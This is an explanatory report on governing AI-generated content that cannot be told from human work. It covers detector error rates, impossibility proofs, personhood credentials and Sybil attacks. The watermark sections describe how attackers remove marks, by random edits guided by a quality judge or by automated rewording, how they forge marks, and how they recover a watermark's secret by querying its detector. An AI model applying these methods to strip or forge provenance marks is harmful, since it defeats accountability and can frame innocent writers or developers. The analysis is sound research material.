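# Governance when AI output cannot be told from human work

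## The problem and the four kinds of response

Schools, publishers, courts, employers and online platforms now receive a great deal of text, images, audio and video made with generative AI, often from people who do not say how they made it. Many of these institutions have rules about such material. A magazine may accept only fiction written by people, a university may forbid AI help with an essay, and a law may require a label on an AI-made video. These rules are easy to apply when an editor or official can tell by looking where a piece of work came from, and the governance problem begins when they no longer can.

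In 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received so many AI-generated stories that it stopped accepting submissions. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recount the episode in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They argue that Clarkesworld, like many institutions, had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much it received, and they describe the same problem at newspapers, academic journals, legislatures and courts. Clarkesworld later reopened, saying it had an adequate way to separate human from machine stories, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or software can keep doing this.

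### What "cannot be told apart" means

AI output is indistinguishable from human work when no test of the content itself (the words, pixels or sounds) separates the two better than chance. The content does not include context, such as who sent the file, from which account, and whether anyone watched the sender make it.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries that draw from all possible essays, one for human writers and one for an AI model, each with its own probability of drawing any given essay. If the lotteries are identical, even a detector with perfect knowledge of both does no better than a coin toss. If they overlap only in part, a detector can be useful, perhaps very useful, but it cannot be certain of the source of an essay that either lottery could have produced.

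Many items from one source carry more information than a single item. Suppose an account posts 500 product reviews and slightly overuses one phrase. The phrase means nothing in one review, but across 500 it may reveal that the account uses AI. More samples help only if AI and human writing differ statistically. Universities seldom have many samples to compare, because, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, the assessor usually has one document and no record of how the student normally writes.

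Mixed work raises a different difficulty because the category is unclear. One student writes an essay and has a model correct the grammar. Another takes an outline from the model and writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument, gets a draft from the model and rewrites each paragraph. Schnell lists cases like these and observes that a label of "human" or "AI" reduces the text's whole history to one bit, using a rule that somebody had to choose. Researchers have chosen different rules. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes, from human-written through low and high AI involvement to fully AI-generated. The demonstration version of the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) counts text as human if a person wrote it and a model polished it.

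The choice affects error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran commercial detectors on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT. The false-positive rate, the share of human work wrongly flagged as AI output, was very low when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold on the same essays when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results. So for mixed work, it makes little sense to ask whether anyone can detect AI help until someone has said which kind of help matters.

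### Detectors, watermarks, provenance records and personhood credentials

Four technical tools come up constantly in this debate, and they do quite different jobs.

A post-hoc detector scores unmarked content by its style or statistics. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero pick up on things like the stock phrases that models overuse.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal, tied to a secret key, that the developer's software places in content as the model generates it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers do not notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices as a whole match it. The signal is weak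 in short passages and in text with only one right answer, and it cannot distinguish text the model wrote from text it heavily edited. Fortune (2025) notes that watermarking also needs the cooperation of AI vendors.

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that describes where the file came from and how people or software changed it. The main open standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see its records under the name Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) states that a valid credential does not show whether the recorded history is true, and that the history may be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a screenshot or a change of format can also strip the record from a file, so a missing record does not show that a person made the content.

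A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that each issuer gives a person at most one. The credential verifies the account holder but not what they post, so a holder can still paste in a page of machine text.

### What weak detection does to people

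Suppose an institution receives 10,000 submissions, 9,000 written by people and 1,000 by a model, and checks them with a detector that has a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is a fair assumption, since *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that Turnitin, a widely used commercial platform, puts its own rate below 1% per document. The detector would wrongly flag 90 people. How bad this is depends on the true-positive rate, the share of AI texts that the detector catches.

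| AI texts caught | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 2% | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The tool flags 90 innocent people in every row, but it catches fewer of the guilty as AI text comes closer to human text. In the bottom row, 90% of flags are wrong. That is the same as the share of human work in the pile, so the tool does no better than choosing at random. The institution may not notice the decline, because it can't work out from the flags alone how many AI texts the tool missed.

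The reliability of a detector's flags depends as much on the share of submissions that are AI-generated as on the detector itself. Schnell considers a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-generated, about 16% of its flags are correct.

A tool too weak to judge any one text can still help estimate how many texts are AI-written. An analyst who knows the error rates behind the table's top row can do this from the 590 flags. If every submission were human, the tool would flag 100. Replacing a human text with an AI one adds 0.49 of a flag on average, so the surplus of 490 points to 1,000 AI texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of AI pages on the web with a more elaborate version of this reasoning, which combines several detectors.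 Its method requires the detectors to err independently. On 1.77 million human-written English pages, two of them did, jointly flagging 5,278 pages against 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text they tended to miss the same items, which pushes the estimate down. If AI text were truly indistinguishable from human text, the method would fail, because an AI text would add no more flags than a human one.

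Institutions mostly use detectors on individuals. NPR (2025) reported on a 17-year-old in Maryland whom teachers had accused of using AI on three assignments. One accusation came with a screenshot of a detector showing a 30.76% probability. She said the work was her own. Schnell notes that a detector's percentage may be a probability, a share of sentences, or a raw score rescaled to look like either, so it is not obvious what such a number means. To reach a finding of misconduct, an institution must infer from the text's resemblance to AI output that a model produced it, then that this student used the model, and then that the student broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. Working writers face the same problem. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes authors who say that editors' detection tools falsely flagged their work.

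*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) argues that detection punishes people who use AI legitimately, for instance to polish their English, while cheaters evade it with "humanizers", software that disguises AI writing.

### Four responses

If inspecting the content is this unreliable, institutions can use other methods. Four responses recur in policy debates, and they differ mainly in what institutions try to find out.

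*Is a distinct person there?* Personhood credentials address this question. They are aimed at Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many separate participants. Adler and colleagues point out that much deception involves no AI content. A large group of automated accounts can push an agenda just by reposting and liking what real people wrote, and even a flawless detector of AI text would find nothing. A forum that allows one verified account per credential makes such a group harder to assemble.

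With signed human content, authors collect evidence of human authorship as they work, so readers don't have to look for signs of AI. A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, and a writer can keep draft histories or work under supervision. Schnell, who favours this approach, concedes that all such evidence is imperfect and that people can manipulate some of it.

*Who answers for the content?* In this kind of response, the law or an institution holds someone responsible for the content, whatever tools they used. That may be the provider (the organisation that develops an AI system and offers it to others) or the deployer (the person or organisation that uses the system and releases its output). In his own paper, for example, Schnell discloses that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro generated portions of early drafts, and he takes full responsibility for the result. A reader who finds an error knows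 who is responsible without knowing which sentences began with the model. This approach works only if the responsible party can be identified. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifiers for AI authors, warns that without a link from an AI author to the human operator there is no traceable chain of accountability.

One response is to add friction, which makes an action take more money, time or effort, whoever or whatever performs it. The usual forms are fees, caps and waiting periods. They restore some of the restraint that the effort of writing used to provide. Adler and colleagues object that payments burden people with low incomes most and do too little to deter the most profitable abuse.

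The four kinds of response depend on one another more than their advocates tend to admit. A cap of three submissions per person requires some way to tell people apart. Holding someone liable requires a name and an address, which a personhood credential is designed to withhold.

### The survival test

Each kind of response is tested by whether it, including its enforcement, would still work if nobody could recognise AI output. This assumption is stricter than the situation in late 2026, when detectors still catch much unaltered AI text, but it is reasonable for testing rules that have to outlast several generations of models.

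Most strategies run into trouble with enforcement. If a journal bars AI systems as authors, honest contributors will comply whether or not the ban is enforced. For other contributors, *AICID* observes that a submission from an AI author looks identical to one from a human, and that only manual investigation can reveal the difference. Editors cannot enforce the ban just by reading the paper closely, but they can partly enforce it by questioning the supposed author or asking for laboratory records.

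European law is a more mixed case. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code to help providers and deployers meet transparency duties that the EU's AI Act imposes from 2 August 2026, including clear labels on deepfakes. A regulator can check whether a known provider marks its output by using the provider's system and looking for the mark, without having to tell AI content from human work. It is much harder to catch a deployer who omits the label and uses an unmarked open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, similarly argues that bad actors can get around watermarks and content credentials, and that these tools do not help detect content from unregulated open-source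 models.

The same distinction applies to teaching. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2025) collects ways to redesign assignments. One is to have students write short pieces in class so that the teacher can recognise later work that departs from their usual voice. This method still judges work by its content, so it fails once a model can imitate the student. An in-person oral examination still works, because the teacher gathers new evidence about what the student understands.

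A submission fee easily passes the test, since a program and a person pay the same amount. But we still need evidence to tell whether the fee does any good and whom it shuts out.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs and formal models show what follows from stated assumptions for every possible detector, not only those on sale. They don't establish whether the assumptions hold. Garland calculates that a detector that catches 80% of AI texts could falsely accuse about 750 of 10,000 students if a tenth of them write very much as a model does. He states that nobody has measured that proportion, and that the example shows the form of the trade-off and is not a forecast for any university.

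Tests measure error rates directly, but only under the conditions of the test. Schnell compares two studies. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors for one standardised exam and reported that they separated human from AI writing almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Both results can be right, but neither shows how a different tool would perform in a different classroom.

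Field records, such as enrolment figures for an identity scheme, show what people do outside the laboratory but usually lack a comparison group. In an audit, researchers send items of known origin through a real system and see what comes out. This can show whether a platform keeps a provenance record, for example, but not whether viewers pay attention to it. Experiments can isolate the effect of a label on belief or trust, although participants know they are in a study and have little at stake. Before-and-after comparisons involve real institutions and real stakes, but other things will have changed in the same months as the fee or cap.

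Legal cases show who had to pay or accept a sanction, and on what grounds. They are a skewed sample because misuse reaches court only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth pursuing. When AI output imitates human work well, these cases may be a small share of all misuse.

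## Proofs about detecting and watermarking AI output

Researchers have proved limits on both watermarks and detectors that examine unmarked text. Most disagreement is about how well the proofs' assumptions fit real texts and attackers.

### The limit for a single unmarked text

A detector typically gives each text a score, and the institution using it picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI output. A lower threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

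The highest possible AUROC depends on how much AI text and human text differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In Schnell's two lotteries, one draws AI texts and the other draws human texts. For any set of texts, each lottery has some probability of drawing a text from that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

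Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys this inequality:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the set of texts that a detector flags at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the chance that an AI text falls in this set, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a human text does. By the definition of TV, the two rates cannot differ by more than TV. The curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge of the plot and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The region above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area, (1 − TV)²/2, from the area of the whole square gives the formula.

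If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. TV also limits how many AI texts a detector can catch at a fixed false-positive rate, because the true-positive rate can be at most the false-positive rate plus TV.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
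|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

In the earlier example, an institution receives 9,000 human submissions and 1,000 from a model. If the total variation distance is 0.2, a detector that flags 90 of the human texts can flag at most 210 of the AI texts. Even at that limit, three in ten accusations would be false and 790 AI texts would go undetected.

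These figures are ceilings, and the best detector may fall far short of them. If a fifth of a model's output consists of texts no person would write, and the rest matches human writing exactly, TV is 0.2. A detector that may flag only 1% of human work can then catch 21% of AI texts by flagging all the texts no person would write and a few others. Sadasivan and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no tighter formula holds in general. In other cases the difference is slight but widespread. If half of human writing is of a kind that the model produces 1.4 times as often as people do, and the other half is of a kind that it produces 0.6 times as often, TV is again 0.2, but a detector with the same 1% limit catches at most 1.4% of AI texts.

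The theorem holds for any two distributions, so "human text" can also mean the writing of one person or one group. If a model's output closely resembles a group's writing, a detector must either flag many members of that group or miss much of the model's output. Garland's calculation about students who write like a model is an example.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed a well-known text watermark, object that chatbots choose words using pseudorandom number generators rather than true chance. These generators turn a short starting value, called a seed, into a long string of numbers that looks random. There are far fewer seeds than possible texts, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of those texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. TV would then be close to 1, and the inequality would limit nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector without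 the seed could not exploit this in any reasonable amount of computing time. They prove that the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for detectors with limited computing power.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve, but they acknowledge that estimating it from samples is extremely difficult because there are so many possible texts. Instead, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group, and compared the resulting sequences in web text and in the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text. This is weak evidence about current systems, because grouping words discards most of what might distinguish two texts, and developers now train chatbots to be helpful rather than to imitate web pages.

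The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 90% of a model's texts at a 1% false-positive rate, TV for those texts is at least 0.89. Commercial detectors still catch much unaltered AI text, so TV for that text must still be large.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but consider it too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from one source, such as a social media account that may be a bot. They apply the same inequality to a batch of independent texts. If the distributions of human and AI text differ at all, the total variation (TV) distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows, so detection can in principle approach perfect accuracy. The number of texts needed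 grows roughly as one over the square of the TV distance between single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

Suppose a test comes out positive for 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. On a single text, it is right 55% of the time. Over 400 texts from one account, it should come out positive about 180 times if a human wrote them and about 220 times if an AI did, with random variation of about 10 either way. Classifying accounts with more than 200 positives as AI will misjudge only 2 or 3% of accounts. With a gap of 1 percentage point, the same accuracy would take 40,000 texts per account.

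Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when they gave it two texts from the same source instead of one.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. If an account posts the same message 500 times, that counts as one sample. Sentences in an essay are less strongly dependent, but they share a topic and often repeat wording. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples and show that detection requires more text as the dependence gets stronger.

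A person's habits make their posts statistically dependent too. Someone who is fond of a phrase that models overuse will use it repeatedly. A detector that treats 500 of their posts as independent draws from human writing in general may count that habit as strong evidence of a bot. A careful analyst would compare the account with how widely individual people vary in their writing.

Sadasivan and colleagues doubt that institutions will have the extra samples when they need them. A teacher cannot reasonably demand several essays per assignment, and people may edit some of a bot's posts. An operator can also spread posts over many accounts so that each has only a few, which is one reason Sybil attacks matter even to people who care only about detection. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare the two results in their survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated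 Text Detection*, and note that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application.

The best possible detector in these proofs compares the exact probabilities of each text under the human and AI distributions, which nobody knows. More samples don't help if the two distributions are identical, though Chakraborty and colleagues think an exact match would be very hard because people write in such varied ways. This variety is a good reason to doubt that a model will reproduce the whole range of human writing, but it is less reassuring about a single account, which only has to pass for one plausible person.

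### What a watermark adds

A watermark avoids the bound by creating a difference on purpose, one that only a holder of the key can see.

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new word, then nudges the model towards green words. If the lists are equally long, a person who does not know the key will pick green words about half the time. A human text of 200 words should therefore contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, and fewer than one in 10,000 such texts would contain at least 130. This guarantee, which post-hoc detectors lack, holds however people write, because the provider chose the key at random and the writer has never seen it.

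Watermarking works only when a model has several plausible outputs to choose from. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest miss rate that any watermark of this general type can achieve. Suppose the false-positive rate is capped at 1% and the watermark leaves the overall frequency of each answer unchanged. Because a person might write any given text, the detector can treat that text as marked under at most 1% of keys. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, the detector can therefore flag that answer in at most 1% of all cases and must miss it in at least 89%.

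For an essay, by contrast, the formula allows a miss rate of zero, because no single wording of the whole essay has a probability anywhere near 1%. A provider could improve detection of the common answer by letting the watermark distort the output. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from that answer to rarer ones would lower the minimum miss rate from 89% to 69%, but the model would then give its preferred answer only 70% of the time. That is a poor tradeoff if the preferred answer is correct.

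*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) builds the same restriction into its definitions. They require a watermark to survive tampering only if the text contains a long enough stretch of high entropy, meaning that the model had many options for what to write there.

### The theorem against strong watermarks

A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without clearly lowering quality. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

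- The attacker can judge quality, at least well enough to tell whether a changed answer is as good as the original.
- Small changes, each with some chance of preserving quality, can lead from the marked answer to the rest of the good answers.

The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the marked answer. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade. This makes the attacker's task much easier than paraphrasing the marked answer carefully.

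A low false-positive rate guarantees that unmarked good answers exist. For any fixed text, the chance that the detector finds a mark, taken over all the keys the provider might have drawn, can be no higher than the false-positive rate. Otherwise, a person who wrote that text would be wrongly accused too often. At a rate of 1%, on average at most 1% of the good answers to a prompt carry the mark. If there are a million good essays on a topic, on average at least 990,000 are unmarked, and the provider cannot lower that minimum without accusing more innocent people.

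The assumption about small changes ensures that the attacker can reach other good answers. The attacker moves among them at random, judging the quality of each new answer to avoid bad ones. After enough moves, the current answer is unrelated to the starting point, much as the order of a well-shuffled deck is unrelated to its original order. It is also unrelated to the key, which the attacker never saw, so the chance that it carries the mark is about 1%, the same as for unwatermarked text. The proof does not depend on how the watermark works, so neither a cleverer design nor a secret detector avoids this result.

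The formal theorem has a weaker and a stronger version. If small changes connect only the answers of at least median quality, the attacker's probability of success is about (1 − false-positive rate)/2, or 45% for a detector with a 10% false-positive rate. If small changes also connect lower-quality answers, the probability approaches 90% for the same detector.

In experiments on three text watermarks and two image watermarks, Zhang and colleagues pushed average detection scores below the usual threshold. GPT-4 judged the loss of quality to be slight.

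In *Watermarking in the Sand*, their plain-language account of the theorem, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) expect better models to help attackers more than defenders, although they do not prove it. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, so a model that can write a good essay can probably also grade one, and the same should become true of images and sound. The three point out that a grade is a single number or a yes or no, which is too short to hold a watermark, so even a model that watermarks its essays can act as the judge. Greater capability does not make watermarks easier to plant and may make them harder, because a user can give a more capable model a longer list of conditions, and each condition leaves fewer acceptable answers to choose among.

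*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested the two assumptions and found that removing a watermark is much less certain than the theorem suggests. Random changes moved the text away from the marked version slowly, and the models that judged quality misclassified 20% of edits. One method of making the changes took 213 seconds per step. These are real obstacles for an attacker today, but faster models with better judgment would reduce them. The experiments also covered only three watermarks and relied on a small group of human judges. Attackers don't have to use the very general method in the proof, either. Sadasivan and colleagues used automated rewording to cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

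### Careless users and restricted attackers

The theorem is about a determined attacker who is free to change anything, but many people who break rules on AI use don't try to remove the watermark. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged leaves it intact, and so does a company that copies product descriptions without considering where they came from.

A weak watermark may be enough for such cases. It resists only a specified range of changes, such as replacing a certain fraction of the words. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for keeping AI output out of training data and for making cheating less convenient.

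The theorem also does not apply to prompts with only one good answer, such as a set of equations whose solution must appear in a fixed format, because the attacker has no other good answer to reach. But this exception does not help the provider, who could not have watermarked the answer either.

Some recent designs target attackers who need to preserve more of the original. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a mark tied to the output's meaning instead of its exact words or pixels, so an edit that preserves the meaning will probably preserve the mark. This is more useful against someone who wants to keep a particular argument or scene than against someone who will accept any good essay.

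*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can remove a watermark from an AI-generated image. The image generators it covers start from a long list of random numbers. The watermark shapes that list, and the detector recovers it approximately from the finished picture. The attacker may study many marked images and send the detector a large batch of queries prepared in advance, then alter a new marked image by up to a fixed amount. Lee and Chang show that this attacker can do essentially no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times (exactly √2) as large as the allowed change. If the mark reliably survives noise of that size, it also survives every attack the proof covers.

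This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because here the attacker can change the original image only by a limited amount, while Zhang and colleagues let the attacker finish with a different picture that suits the prompt equally well. How far each result applies depends on what the attacker wants. Someone spreading a fake photograph of a particular event needs that image, but a spammer can use any passable picture.

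Lee and Chang also show that a public detector, which lets readers check content for themselves, can help attackers break a watermark. Google already lets the public check content for its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic has announced a detection interface for its text watermark. Lee and Chang attribute this trend partly to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. They break an earlier image watermark whose designers had proved it secure against attackers with no access to the detector. From the detector's answers to a batch of queries, an attacker can reconstruct the watermark's long-term secret and use it on every later image. Lee and Chang's own guarantee covers only attackers who fix their queries in advance, not those who choose each query after seeing the last answer.

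### Forged marks

People can also misuse a detector to incriminate someone. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model many times, learned enough of its hidden pattern to imitate it, and wrote text that the detector classified as the model's output. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. An attacker could use such a forgery to make a developer look responsible for offensive text.

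They found a similar weakness in detectors that keep a database of everything a model has written and search it for close matches. A malicious teacher could ask the model to reword an innocent student's essay. The database would then contain a near copy, and the search would flag the student's original.

The usual guarantee about false positives assumes that the writer has had no contact with the key or with anything made using it, so it does not cover forgery. That assumption may fail even for honest people. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give the example of a user who reads a chatbot's answers and then rewrites them substantially. They add that, as watermarked text spreads, some fully human writing may also come to resemble the watermark's pattern.

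Lin and colleagues construct a watermark whose detector flags a text only if it is close to something the model produced. The software generates text in blocks and computes a digital signature for each one, which is a string that only the holder of a secret key can create but others can check. It hides each signature in the wording of the next block. An ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single character changes, so the software signs a fingerprint of the block that still lets the detector recognise a slightly altered version. To forge a mark, an attacker would have to create a new signature without the key or find a very different text that matches an existing fingerprint, and standard cryptographic assumptions rule out both.

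The detector can also recover the passage that the model wrote. If somebody changes a few words of a chatbot's harmless answer to make it offensive, the mark survives because the text is still close to the original, but the recovered passage shows what the model produced. A teacher could see the AI text that a student had worked from and judge whether that use was permitted. The recovered text is far better evidence than a detector's percentage, although it does not establish who asked the chatbot for it.

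The construction tolerates substitutions but is not guaranteed to survive insertions or deletions, which can shift later blocks out of alignment. It also requires text in which the model had plenty of choice. The impossibility theorem also applies to this watermark, so a determined user can still remove it. Lin and colleagues improve only the strength of the evidence when the detector finds a mark.

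### Unmarked models and missing marks

The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so people who run an open-weight model themselves can skip that step. Some developers of image generators train the mark into the model instead, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that watermarking could prevent misuse only if all the major text generators used it, since people who wanted to avoid detection would otherwise choose one that did not. Even if a law required known companies to watermark their output, people could keep using copies of unmarked models they had already downloaded.

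For these reasons, a missing mark does not prove where a text came from. In the framework that He and colleagues use, the detector chooses between two hypotheses: a watermarked model produced the text, or a person or an unwatermarked model did. Human writing and unmarked AI writing fall under the same hypothesis, so even a perfect watermark detector does not tell them apart.

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 AI texts in the earlier pile carry a mark and that the detector makes no mistakes. It finds all 700, and 300 of the remaining 9,300 submissions are AI-generated. An unmarked submission now has, on average, about a 3% chance of being AI-generated, down from 10%. But those 300 include the work of everyone who deliberately chose an unmarked model or removed the mark, the people the institution most wants to catch. The institution can use a mark as evidence against someone but cannot treat a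 missing mark as proof that a person did the work.

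## What credentials and signatures can prove

An institution that can't tell from reading a text whether AI wrote it can still check the account that posted it or the signature attached to it, using personhood credentials or signed provenance records. Both depend on cryptography and on organisations that vouch for people or keys, so they keep working as models write better, but they prove less than people often assume.

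### Why someone has to vouch for people

The computer scientist John Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central trusted authority, one participant in a network can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. Those conditions are that all participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their checks on one another.

Computers in Douceur's model get information about each other only through messages. Two accounts can directly show that they belong to different participants only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. This is weak protection. If the puzzle is easy enough for the least powerful honest participant, someone with 50 times that computing power can run 50 accounts. If newcomers solve their puzzles at different times, one person can solve them one after another on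 a single computer and open any number of accounts. Most websites let people join whenever they want, so a sign-up puzzle requires computing work for each account but doesn't cap the number.

A CAPTCHA, the test with distorted letters or pictures, is a puzzle of this sort that uses human attention instead of computing power. Adler and colleagues note that operators of automated scripts have long paid people a fraction of a cent to solve each one, and that AI systems can now solve many of them directly.

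Asking members to vouch for newcomers does not keep out invented people. If a forum admits anyone whom three existing members vouch for, three dishonest members can get any number of invented people admitted. Douceur shows that an attacker may not need accomplices. If 3,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker can present a different name to each of 1,000 separate groups of three, pass each group's test in turn, and end up with 1,000 accepted accounts.

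The remaining option is to rely on the authority, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for making sure the authority assigns each person only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### How a personhood credential works

An ordinary identity check would meet Douceur's requirement, but it would also reveal users' identities to every website. Adler and colleagues want to limit how many credentials a person can hold without revealing who that person is, so they set two requirements. Under the first, credential limits, each issuer gives a person only one credential and sets an expiry date or periodically checks that the original holder still has it. Under the second, unlinkable pseudonymity, people use a separate pseudonym at each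 service, and nobody can use the credential to connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

Several cryptographic designs could meet these requirements. Adler and colleagues sketch one in which an issuer keeps a list of valid keys. Suppose Maria wants to join a forum that allows one account per person. She first shows the issuer, perhaps with her passport, that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. Her phone generates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list. Nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one. The issuer records that someone has used this passport number, which blocks a second enrolment, but does not record which key belongs to it. In other designs, the issuer signs Maria's secret in a concealed form instead of keeping a list.

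When Maria joins the forum, her phone has to show that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a common illustration, a person proves to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so 20 right answers in a row would happen by luck less than once in a million attempts. The friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Maria's phone answers mathematical challenges in a similar way to prove that she holds a private key matching some public key on the issuer's list.

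The forum also needs to notice if Maria comes back for a second account. Her phone combines her private key with the forum's name, in a calculation that nobody can reverse, to produce a number called a nullifier. The proof covers this calculation too, so she cannot make the number up. The same key and forum always give the same nullifier, so the forum would spot a second application from Maria at once, and it can refuse her nullifier if it has banned her. At a dating site, her key gives a different nullifier with no visible relation to the first. A service that wants to allow three accounts per person can count the accounts opened with each nullifier.

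This privacy covers only the credential. Websites can still recognise Maria by her browser settings or email address. Adler and colleagues also warn that a record of when each key joined the list could reveal which key is hers.

If Maria loses her phone, an issuer that kept no link between her and her key does not know which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates so that a lost credential soon becomes useless. In the simple design above, a new key produces new nullifiers, so a banned user who obtained a replacement credential would look like a new user. Issuers therefore need a replacement process that is easy to use after losing a phone but makes it hard to get a second identity.

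### Deciding who is a new person

The cryptography can only preserve a limit that the issuer enforced at enrolment. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to enforce it, which issuers can combine.

Government documents are the obvious starting point because states already limit how many each person gets. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can check. Identity cards in the United States often lack such a chip, so remote checks rely on a photograph or video of the card, which AI can fake. Some people also hold documents from two countries, and around 850 million people have no official identification.

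Nearly everyone has irises and fingerprints, which makes biometric enrolment more inclusive. But the issuer must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so small error rates add up. If the scans of two different people matched by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 100 million members would have nearly a one in ten chance of a false match. Adler and colleagues also say that accuracy may differ between demographic groups, that it is hard to verify that a scanning device has no hidden weakness, and that many civil liberties groups object to biometric systems altogether.

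Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but much weaker evidence that they have not already enrolled, because someone who belongs to several separate social circles can collect a credential from each. This is Douceur's problem again, and the usual remedy is to add documents or biometrics.

Adler and colleagues do not choose among these methods and say they disagree about which is best. They argue for having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one for access to the internet. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, a determined person could open five accounts there, but that is too few to imitate a mass movement.

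### What a digital signature establishes

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. A common type is 64 characters long whether the file holds a tweet or a film. Changing one pixel or comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

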